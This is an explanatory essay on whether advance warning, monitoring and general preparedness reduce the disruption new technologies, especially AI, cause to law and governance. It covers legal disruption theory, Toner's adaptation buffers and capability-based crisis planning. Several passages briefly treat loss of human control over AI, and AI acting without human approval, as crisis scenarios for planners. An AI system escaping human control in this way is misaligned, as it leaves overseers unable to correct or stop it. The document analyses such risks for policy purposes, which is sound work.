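# Whether advance warning and monitoring reduce the disruption that new technologies cause to governance

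## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Governance disruption happens when a technology changes what people can do and laws, agencies or international agreements can no longer serve their purpose as a result. A safety rule may assume a kind of machine that manufacturers have stopped building. A regulator may have no power over a new product, or a treaty may depend on inspections that a new weapon defeats. One common explanation is that the technology caught institutions unprepared. If so, early warning and steady monitoring should prevent much of the disruption. In other explanations, the main cause is weak general capacity, interests and missing authority, or, for artificial intelligence (AI), the technology's speed.

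The explanation a government accepts for the disruption will affect what it funds. Forecasting offices, tests of new products and reporting duties make sense if ignorance is the problem, but much less sense if ministers already know what is coming and cannot or will not act.

### What counts as governance disruption

Much of the vocabulary comes from legal scholars who worked on AI in Copenhagen. In *International Law Does Not Compute*, Maas (2019) asked whether AI would bring the development, displacement or destruction of the global legal order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020) turned that distinction into a general model, which they expect to fit other technologies with minor changes. The model begins with a "disruptive moment", when lawyers and officials realise that a technology, or behaviour it makes possible, poses a problem the existing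 rules do not handle. This moment need not be sudden. Nuclear weapons may have made it immediately clear that the old legal order was no longer enough, but in other fields small mismatches accumulate until the problem becomes obvious.

In this model, legal development means that legislators and courts repair the law within the existing legal system. They may have to write rules for conduct that no law covers, settle whether an old rule applies, redraw a rule that now covers too much or too little, or replace an obsolete one. A law can become obsolete because the behaviour it governs dies out, an assumption behind it stops being true, or enforcement becomes too expensive. Expense became a problem for US wiretapping when telephone networks turned digital, and the government responded by requiring telephone companies to choose network designs that kept wiretaps practicable.

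Displacement happens when officials use the technology itself in place of ordinary legal processes. A police force that identifies drivers by camera and issues penalties automatically is a mild case. Displacement would go further if engineers could design the road system so that speeding was impossible, since nobody would then need to state a speed limit. In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, Maas (2021) considers how international law might be affected by automating rule-making and arbitration, automating monitoring and enforcement, or replacing law outright with designed controls on behaviour.

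Destruction means that attempts at repair keep failing. A particular body of law erodes or, more rarely, a technology weakens the authority of law in general. Liu and colleagues give cyberweapons as an example of erosion. Many people had seen the problem and called for global rules, but no treaty on cyberwarfare had followed by the time the article appeared, because attackers are hard to identify, compliance is hard to monitor and governments were deadlocked.

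Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) extended the analysis from law to governance. According to Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book's concept of disruption covers the substance of the law, the processes that create and apply it, and the political foundations that give it legitimacy. This is broader than the definition at the start of this section because it includes displacement even where automation strengthens enforcement. Under the narrower definition, a police force's adoption of facial recognition is disruptive only if it causes some law or agency to stop working.

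Disruption is also different from harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) argue that disruption needs its own assessment, because it can be good, bad or ambiguous, and because a high-risk system need not be very disruptive and a very disruptive system need not be high-risk. Their subject is social disruption, which includes changes in norms and in concepts such as authorship, but the distinction also applies to governance. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian does terrible harm but does little to disrupt governance, because the criminal law deals with the case much as its drafters intended. A new kind of vehicle may disrupt governance without hurting anyone, if it leaves the police without a rule to apply.

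Business disruption is also separate from disruption to governance. A company that loses its customers to a cheaper product may go bankrupt, and existing law may handle the bankruptcy well.

### A ship without a crew

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, another review of Maas's book, gives a small example of how technology can make an assumption behind a law false. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, a word that made no difference while every vessel had people aboard. A cargo ship steered by software, or by an operator ashore, does not fit the definition, so it is unclear which of the duties and protections that attach to ships apply to it. An amendment can fix this, and Chesterman thinks most of the trouble AI causes for law is similarly manageable, since AI mostly changes activities that already fall under some jurisdiction.

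Even an easy repair can take a long time. Committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began reviewing how their rules should treat autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. The code still makes the ship's master responsible for the vessel at all times, but drops the assumption that the master is on board. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a period of experience with the voluntary code will be followed by adoption of a mandatory one by 1 July 2030, which will enter into force on 1 January 2032.

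That makes roughly fourteen years from the first review to a binding rule. This may well be soon enough, because fully crewless and remotely operated ships are still few and the IMO has been able to watch trials at sea while it negotiated. It would be far too slow for a technology that spread in two years.

### A weak claim and a strong one

A clear statement of the claim about warning has to distinguish three terms. Advance warning is specific information about what a technology will be able to do or cause, received before the technology has wide effects. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information on a technology's capabilities, spread and effects. Preparedness means having the legal powers, staff, plans and equipment to respond before anyone needs them. An institution can have one of these without the others. For example, a fire brigade is prepared for fires it has had no warning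 of, while a ministry can read an accurate forecast and have no power to act on it.

The weak claim is that warning lowers disruption, other things equal. If two agencies have the same powers, budgets and opponents, and one learns of a new technology a year earlier, that agency should do better on average. Marchiori and colleagues make a similar point about preparedness, arguing that the same rapid change can disrupt a society more or less depending on its institutions, regulatory frameworks and public knowledge. Liu and colleagues call preparing the legal system for reasonably foreseeable challenges a rational hedge. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures the effect. The weak claim is hard to dispute, partly because it would be true even if the effect were tiny.

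The strong claim is that unpreparedness is the main cause of governance disruption. If it is right, good warnings and standing plans would have prevented most of the disruption in most of the serious past cases, even with the same technology, interested parties and distribution of authority. The weak claim does not imply this, just as the fact that smoke alarms save lives does not imply that a shortage of them is the main cause of deaths by fire.

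The term "main cause" raises two difficulties. First, causes interact. If an agency needs both a warning and the authority to act on it, lacking either is enough to cause the whole failure, so the "main" cause can only be whichever is missing more often. Second, "unprepared" can be read so broadly that the strong claim is true by definition. Legal powers are part of preparedness, so when an industry lobbies a legislature into refusing an agency the powers it asked for, someone could call the agency unprepared and count the case in favour of the strong claim, even though lobbying plainly caused the damage. The claim is worth testing only if such cases count against it, so "unprepared" has to mean a failure of information or planning that a willing government could have corrected.

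### Lead time and response time

A warning takes effect through several steps. It starts with a signal, such as an experimental result, an accident or a company's report. Somebody has to verify the signal, which means finding out whether it is true and what it implies. Somebody with authority then has to decide what to do, and other people have to carry out the decision.

For AI, most of the signals that matter concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These signals may come from a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. They may also come from developer notice, which is information that a developer gives a government about a model or an incident, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

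Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the moment when the capability is widely available or does harm. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can shorten lead time because a developer cannot recall the copies. Response time is the total time the institution needs to verify the warning, decide on a response and implement it. The institution completes its response in time if the lead time is at least as long as the response time.

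Suppose that an agency needs 2 months to verify a warning, 3 to decide and 12 to implement the decision, so that its response time is 17 months. With a lead time of 24 months it finishes with 7 to spare. With a lead time of 9 months, verification and decision use up 5, and the remaining 4 are enough for a third of the implementation. In general, if *L* is the lead time and *V*, *D* and *I* are the times for verification, decision and implementation, the share of the response in place when the harm begins is

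(*L* − *V* − *D*) / *I*,

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one.

Under this formula, whose figures are invented, each extra month of warning adds a twelfth of the response when lead time is between 5 and 17 months. An extra month adds nothing below 5 months, because the agency is still verifying and deciding when the harm begins, or above 17, because the work would have been finished anyway. The value of earlier warning therefore depends heavily on how much lead time an institution already has, and a study that found no benefit in one field would be weak evidence about another.

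Preparedness shortens the time a response takes. If the agency had already hired its staff and drafted its orders, so that implementation took 4 months instead of 12, a lead of 9 months would be exactly enough. Monitoring may lengthen the lead by picking up the signal sooner, and may also shorten verification. If verification took 1 month and everything else stayed the same, including the 12-month implementation, a lead of 9 months would leave 5 months for implementation instead of 4.

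### What the arithmetic leaves out

It is often unclear what point to measure advance warning from. Liu and colleagues distinguish several obstacles that can keep a technology from affecting law. The means may not exist yet, nobody may have noticed a particular use for them, or people may know of the use but hold back, perhaps because they find it repugnant. Disruption can follow when any of these obstacles is removed, and people may discover a new use or break a taboo abruptly and long after the invention. Forecasts based on a technology's known properties are most plausible for the first obstacle, so an accurate warning about an invention can still miss the use that later causes disruption.

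Some warnings are false alarms. In the 1960s legal scholars proposed a treaty for the centre of the Earth, and in the 1970s others worked on regulating weather control. Liu and colleagues say that both efforts now look odd, but that such work could also be seen as prudent. False alarms take staff away from other work, and officials who have responded to several may be slower to believe the next warning.

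The formula also counts every response as an improvement, though a response can do harm. Chesterman points to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s law under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. Liu and colleagues warn that treaties can fix in place the list of problems negotiators had in mind, which makes the law less able to deal with others. Vivid examples can also distort rules. In 2019 Virginia, California and China all passed rules on deepfakes, realistic fake media generated by AI, and Liu and colleagues worried that the focus on faked images and video would draw attention away from faked text, which propagandists might find more useful. Acting early is therefore risky, while waiting makes the risks clearer but the remedy harder to apply. This difficulty is known as the dilemma of control.

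Implementing a third of a measure does not always bring a third of its benefit. A vaccination campaign that has reached a third of the population already protects people, while a treaty with a third of the ratifications it needs may not protect anyone yet.

The most serious omission is probably in the decision step. In the example, deciding takes a fixed three months, but Liu and colleagues note that the law often stays unchanged after a disruptive moment because of neglect, lobbying or deadlock. If a legislature is deadlocked, *D* has no definite value and no lead time is long enough.

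### Four positions

Defenders of the strong claim hold that institutions fail mainly because they are unprepared when new technologies arrive, so warning and monitoring are the best remedy. Advocates of general capacity think specific forecasts are too unreliable to build on. They would rather spend the money on skilled staff, flexible powers, gradual adjustment and resilience, which is the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. A more political view is that institutions usually know enough but fail because powerful parties gain from inaction or because nobody has the authority to act. A fourth position, specific to AI, is that lead times have become so much shorter than response times that even a good warning comes too late.

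The disagreement is partly about values and budgets, but much of it is about facts. In past disruptions, how often did the responsible institutions lack a usable warning, and how often did they have one and not use it? Do tests of AI models before release find the abilities that turn out to matter, and does what developers know reach officials who can act on it? Did governments' general preparations serve them as well as a specific warning would have? How many months now pass between the first sign of an AI capability and its wide availability, and how many does a government need to check the sign, decide and act?

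## The case that unpreparedness is the main cause of disruption

Defenders of this view argue that a technology does less damage to institutions that have prepared for it, and that monitoring gives governments more time to prepare. They say governments should also be able to get warning of dangerous AI capabilities, because these appear at a few large developers before they spread. If a technology disrupts governance anyway, they think the most likely reason is that nobody in authority was watching, or that nobody used the time to plan.

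Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that a lack of detailed and timely information causes or worsens many of the problems AI poses for governments. This comes close to saying that unpreparedness is the main cause of disruption, but it is a weaker claim. Most other works on this side recommend what governments should do next, and a reader could accept every recommendation while blaming past failures on lobbying or slow legislatures.

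### The same technology in different places

In judging the risk of releasing an open-weight model, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs the amount of harm a society can absorb against the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the setting in which they would use it. The same model can therefore pose an unacceptable risk in one country and a tolerable one in another. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the more familiar example of collisions between cars and pedestrians in the United Kingdom, which rose and then fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, while people went on driving.

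A sceptic can reply that rich, well-run countries have more plans and also cope better for other reasons, such as good hospitals and competent officials, so the benefits attributed to plans may come from general capacity. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests a way to separate the two. It distinguishes vulnerability, meaning background conditions such as population health and ordinary healthcare capacity, from coping capacity, which for a biological attack includes emergency plans, trained specialists and stockpiles of medicines. Researchers could compare countries that are about equally vulnerable but differ in coping capacity. The release of an open-weight model would suit this comparison because the identical model becomes available almost everywhere on the same day. If the countries with better plans and stockpiles fared no better, the premise would be doubtful.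 Until someone makes that comparison, the premise rests mainly on historical cases.

### Time to act

Whittlestone and Clark list several uses of AI that caught governments off guard, including facial recognition, deepfakes and recommendation systems that may radicalise viewers. They point out that the underlying technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade. On this account, governments had plenty of lead time but lost most of it because nobody was following the research. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of lead time used better, in which two US research agencies, DARPA for defence and ARPA-H for health, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software vulnerabilities to spread.

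Smoking, an example that Bernardi and colleagues raise themselves, fits this premise poorly. Societies took decades to act after the harm was widely understood, so they lacked neither information nor time. Bernardi and colleagues give three general reasons why known risks go unaddressed: the people who need to act do not share the same understanding; institutions lack money, skills or the means to solve collective problems; and countries fail to coordinate. A defender of the strong claim can answer that governments could remedy much of this in advance, for example by funding an agency before a crisis. This is a fair answer where governments lack staff or plans. But it does not help when a government understands the danger and prefers not to act, so such cases count against the claim.

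### What governments would monitor

Whittlestone and Clark's remedy is a permanent public capacity to measure features of AI systems, such as accuracy, repeatedly so that officials notice changes.

Some of the monitoring would cover systems already in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that several companies' facial analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark want governments to run such tests continuously.

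The rest would cover capabilities still in development. Officials would track scores on standard tests, the number of papers in each field, the size of datasets and the computing power that developers use. If systems for attacking software were improving faster than systems for defending it, for example, a government could move research money towards defence. Computing power may be the earliest sign of new capabilities, because the amount used to train a language model is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

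Whittlestone and Clark want governments to set the questions and keep the core data themselves, even if universities or companies do much of the work. They expect this to produce findings that fit actual decisions and to build a group of civil servants who understand the technology. They warn that the plan could fail if a government creates a measurement body with no connection to policymakers. To avoid this, they suggest starting with small pilot projects that a specific policy team has requested, such as a national record of harms caused by AI or a competition to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems.

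A newer difficulty is that outsiders can see less than they could in 2021. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to read published research and test products that any customer could buy, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. An agency that can examine a model only after its release has already lost part of the lead time. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require developers to test their models and share what they learn. This could restore the lost time, but the warning would then depend on how well developers test their models and how candidly they report the results.

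### Artificial canaries

No agency can monitor everything, so it needs a way to choose which signs to watch. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes one. Researchers pick an event they want warning of and ask experts which milestones lead to it. The experts then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. The "canaries", or early warning signs, are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that later progress must pass through.

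One of their examples is voter manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. The campaigners might answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Machine learning researchers and specialists in language development would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing. If a skill such as sentiment analysis (detecting the attitude a text expresses) turned out to make several others possible, regulators would know to monitor it.

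The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the limits of existing methods. Cremer and Whittlestone turned those limits into milestones and drew the graph themselves, so they treat the result as a demonstration of the method, not a forecast. One of their three candidate canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they thought would make continual learning possible.

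Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the graph may be mistaken and draw attention to the wrong research, and that a good graph might help developers reach the dangerous capability sooner. They reply that the realistic alternative is for officials to rely on individual scholars' guesses, which are likely to be worse, and that spending a little too much on false alarms is better than missing a major change. The second argument holds only while officials still believe the alarms.

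A harder problem is that the method assumes some delay between one milestone and the next. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a canary capability could lead to very rapid progress on the rest, and suggest adding estimates of timing to the graphs. The problem is serious because, according to Pilz and colleagues, a model's performance on the measure its developers train it to improve rises smoothly, but the resulting practical abilities may appear abruptly. If one large training run produced several linked abilities at once, even a correct graph would give no lead time.

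### Why a few developers should see the danger first

Developers spend money on computation, and computation yields performance. In Pilz and colleagues' model, if *i* is the amount invested, *f*ₕ the computation a dollar buys and *f*ₐ the performance that computation yields, then performance is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, a given level of performance costs less each year, which lets more people reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the "performance effect"), so the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities while others are catching up with the old ones. Most dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, so the biggest spenders should usually encounter them first.

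The cost of training AI to a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, about every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost every six and a half months, which implies a roughly 160-fold fall in four years. The actual cost of training such a classifier fell more than 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3.

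If the cost of creating a dangerous capability halved every six and a half months, one that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million a little over three and a half years later. That would be a useful amount of warning. The estimate is rough because its rates come from image recognition. There would also be no wait if a developer published the model's weights or a thief stole them.

Some dangers may not begin at the largest developers. *Small models, big threats* (2026) is about risks from models that need little computation, which a government watching only those developers could miss. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. They also accept that developers may overlook a capability until the public has the model, in which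 case nobody receives a warning. They argue that most dangerous capabilities will probably still appear first in large general-purpose models, and that rigorous testing will reveal more of them. This seems reasonable for hacking, but it doesn't address the risk from specialised biological models.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner bases a policy on this pattern of early discovery and later spread. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to indefinitely prevent malicious actors from getting AI that could help cause a catastrophe. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and build safeguards into AI systems. Toner shares their fear of AI-assisted attacks, but she thinks that indefinite restrictions would fail and would become steadily more invasive as they failed.

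Her main distinction is between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time. These need enormous computing clusters, which only a few organisations can build, so a government might be able to keep track of them. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The cost of reaching that level falls over time, so the number of people a government must watch keeps growing.

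Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

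This delay, Toner's adaptation buffer, is still valuable because it gives governments time to prepare when they know what attackers will soon be able to do. To counter hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, adding the best models' abilities to widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and planning for recovery from a major attack. To counter biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease surveillance. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly describes a narrow window in which societies can prepare deliberately while threats from open-weight models remain comparatively limited.

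A buffer lasts longer if it ends later or starts sooner. To delay its end, Toner supports limited restrictions and values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. Better forecasting can make the buffer start sooner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she dated the start of a buffer from when people can predict a capability fairly specifically, which may be before any model has it. Companies' "uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with tasks such as making a biological weapon, can bring that moment forward. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

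Toner concedes that buffers may be too short, and there are signs that some will be. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a security executive estimated that open-weight models would catch up with a new system for finding software vulnerabilities in about six months, while Anthropic, the system's developer, thought the defensive work might take years. A new technique could also make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Her argument also covers only misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of control over AI, because people have long experience of criminals acquiring stronger tools but none of machines more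 capable than themselves.

### What to do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for finding useful measures, based on a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation leaves the capability and its spread as they are, but it can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider effects.

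Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' names and contact details harder to find, and a credible threat of punishment may deter others. When messages arrive anyway, staff training and warning software make employees less likely to fall for them. The company can also limit its most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

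If the criminal still gets in and sells weapon designs to a foreign state, some remedies remain. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The buyer may also need engineers with practical knowledge that isn't written down, and the government can reduce those engineers' incentives to work abroad.

Most of these measures have to be in place before the attack, as the position predicts, but few of them depend on knowing anything about AI. A company that adopted them to guard against ordinary human fraudsters would be nearly as well protected as one that had received a precise forecast about language models. The forecast mainly adds a reason to act now and a sense of which measures to put first. For this example, at least, the framework makes a better case for preparedness than for advance warning.

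Some threats may have no good adaptation. Rob Wiblin raised this concern when he interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, and said people worry about it most in biology. If amateurs could start pandemics, fighting each one might cost so much that the only real option would be to prevent access to the models. *Small models, big threats* similarly argues that using AI to design and deploy a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population. Toner answered that dangerous models will spread regardless, so adaptation is the better use of effort even if it may fail. She also thinks people exaggerate how inevitable severe attacks are, since many that sound easy have apparently never happened and security agencies do watch likely attackers.

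This is a good argument for adaptation as a policy, but it does little to support the claim that unpreparedness is the main cause of disruption. If no available measure would have stopped a harm, earlier notice would not have stopped it either, and the cause is the technology.

### Evidence that would count against the position

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build the capacity to monitor AI, companies would deploy harmful systems that officials had no tools to deal with, surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws, and industry would fund measurement that suited its own interests. Lobbying could cause most of these problems too, so even if all the predictions came true, they would be only weak evidence that unpreparedness is to blame. The prediction about hurried laws is the most useful because it can be tested by comparing governments. Those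 that monitor AI well should be surprised less often and legislate less hastily than those that do not. If they did no better, the case for monitoring would be much weaker.

Cases where institutions had a usable warning and enough time to act on it, but failed anyway, would be more damaging to the strong claim. Because that claim is about most serious disruptions, a few such cases would not matter, but a majority would refute it. Evidence that institutions with skilled staff and flexible powers, but no specific warning, regularly did as well as those with one would also weaken the claim.

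These cases are hard to count fairly. After any disaster, a search will find someone who predicted something like it, so a warning should count only if it was specific and reached people who could act. Successful preparation is easy to undercount, because little happens and few people write about it. A study that starts from famous failures will therefore miss many of the institutions that received a warning and coped. A better study would start from the warnings and follow what each institution did next.

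Toner's judgement about biological weapons allows a test of this kind, because it concerns a specific capability and has a date. Suppose models that can help novices make known pathogens become widely available. If governments have by then tightened DNA screening, built up stockpiles and expanded disease surveillance, and these measures limit the damage, that will support the position. If they have done little despite explicit public notice since 2025, ignorance will be a poor explanation.

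## The case for general capacity and gradual adaptation over specific warnings

Advocates of general capacity doubt that officials can predict which effects of a technology will matter. If officials usually cannot, a plan based on a specific warning will often address the wrong event, and skills and powers that suit many events will be more useful.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge introduced the dilemma of control in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that by the time people know enough about a technology's harmful effects to justify changing it, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the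 trouble with leaded petrol. Today those effects are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction. Collingridge expected these to fail, because people who decide about a new technology cannot put probabilities on consequences they have not imagined. He advised them to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage before they undo it.

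Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), collect the practical advice that follows from this. Governments should keep several technical options alive, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and favour low fixed costs when they cannot tell what a correction would cost. Collingridge applied these tests to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects take years to build, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure, so mistakes are expensive to correct. He also argued that acting on a mistaken forecast can make it appear correct. If planners who fear a shortage build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand, consumers may use the extra electricity.

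Governments still need monitoring under this approach, because nobody can correct a mistake quickly without noticing it. Collingridge wanted people to keep scrutinising technologies that were already well established. On his view, an office that forecasts capabilities is of little use to a government, which would gain much more from an office that measures the effects of systems people already rely on. It could do this through continuous tests, such as those Whittlestone and Clark recommend for facial recognition.

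### How well the dilemma has held up

Croy objects that easily corrected decisions cost more, and that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much extra to spend. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors, and choosing a sensible amount requires predicting roughly how frequent and how serious the errors will be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy adds that if ignorance really were total, there would be no more reason to choose the flexible path than any other.

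Croy answers that ignorance is usually partial. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol cars. Croy therefore recommends a weaker rule, that some of the options being developed, but not necessarily all, should be easy to correct.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Parson compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience managing environmental and safety risks, and finds that it is real but much less of an obstacle than it sounds. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new factory process may give off pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators can control them without forecasting what the process will lead to. Regulation still tends to come late, for example after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but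 it does catch up.

In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers cannot calculate every route to a disaster. Parson argues that both have nevertheless been managed well because a few competent operators run them and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety. Engineers and operators can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure each layer will stop.

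The hardest environmental cases involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm. For example, manufacturers were already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when chemists found in the 1970s that the chemicals destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere. Parson expects a new mechanism of harm to be a better sign of trouble than a new technology. Risks are also hard to manage when they depend on how people react to an invention, or when one name, such as "artificial intelligence", covers many different capabilities.

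If Parson is right, specific warnings are much more valuable for some AI risks than for others. A police force that already investigates fraud needs little warning to recognise fraud committed with a chatbot. But a loss of human control over an AI system would be a new kind of event, and officials might not recognise it without warning.

Where waiting could allow serious harm, Parson wants governments to adopt controls earlier and on weaker evidence, rather than wait and correct their mistakes later. Expert agencies would then tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. Genus and Stirling make a related point, that Collingridge's preference for small steps fits badly with problems like climate change that call for large and urgent ones.

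### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, think this is the wrong method for AI because AI involves what planners call "deep uncertainty", where experts cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, or even on what they are. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider too unlikely, and Mengesha and colleagues think many of the most serious AI risks are among those left out.

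They propose instead to ask which government capabilities would be useful in many different futures, an approach that borrows from defence planning and Dutch flood protection. They begin with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and they aim to find a scenario for each combination. If several scenarios fit the same combination, they use the most severe.

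This procedure guards against collecting only the scenarios everyone is already thinking about. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

The next step is to list the capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters then screen each capability against each scenario by asking whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

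The result is a large grid of ratings. A government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims, then score each capability by the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is needed, has an effectiveness of at least 2, and has side effects of 2 or less |
| Decisive-only | it has an effectiveness of 3 and side effects of 2 or less |
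| Do-no-harm | it has an effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of 1 |
| Load-bearing | the response would fail without it and it has an effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens human existence |

None of the rules uses the probability of a scenario, so officials who disagree about what is coming can still use the same grid. Officials with different attitudes to risk can also use it by choosing different rules.

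Mengesha and colleagues have so far tried the method on a small scale. The full grid would have 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, but they have rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves and treat the results as tentative.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, the top capability was containing a model's deployment, which met the rule in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4%. The raters thought coordination would help almost everywhere but would rarely end a crisis by itself, and that containment could end one but would be needed less often.

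The raters also judged that a government could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

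With so few ratings, the exact figures mean little. The stable ranking would be valuable if it held up in a larger study, because a government could then start on coordination before settling its arguments about risk. For instance, it could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis at little cost. But the method relies on prediction more than it seems to. As Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios takes the place of the missing probabilities, and a different team would choose different scenarios.

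### Britain's influenza plan

Mengesha and colleagues cite Britain's preparations for a pandemic as a warning against planning for one likely event. Hallett (2024), chair of the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, concludes in its first report, *Module 1*, that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The British government's 2019 risk assessment contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new disease other than influenza made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and none in Britain. Covid-19 fell between the two, with more than 225,000 deaths in the UK by June 2023.

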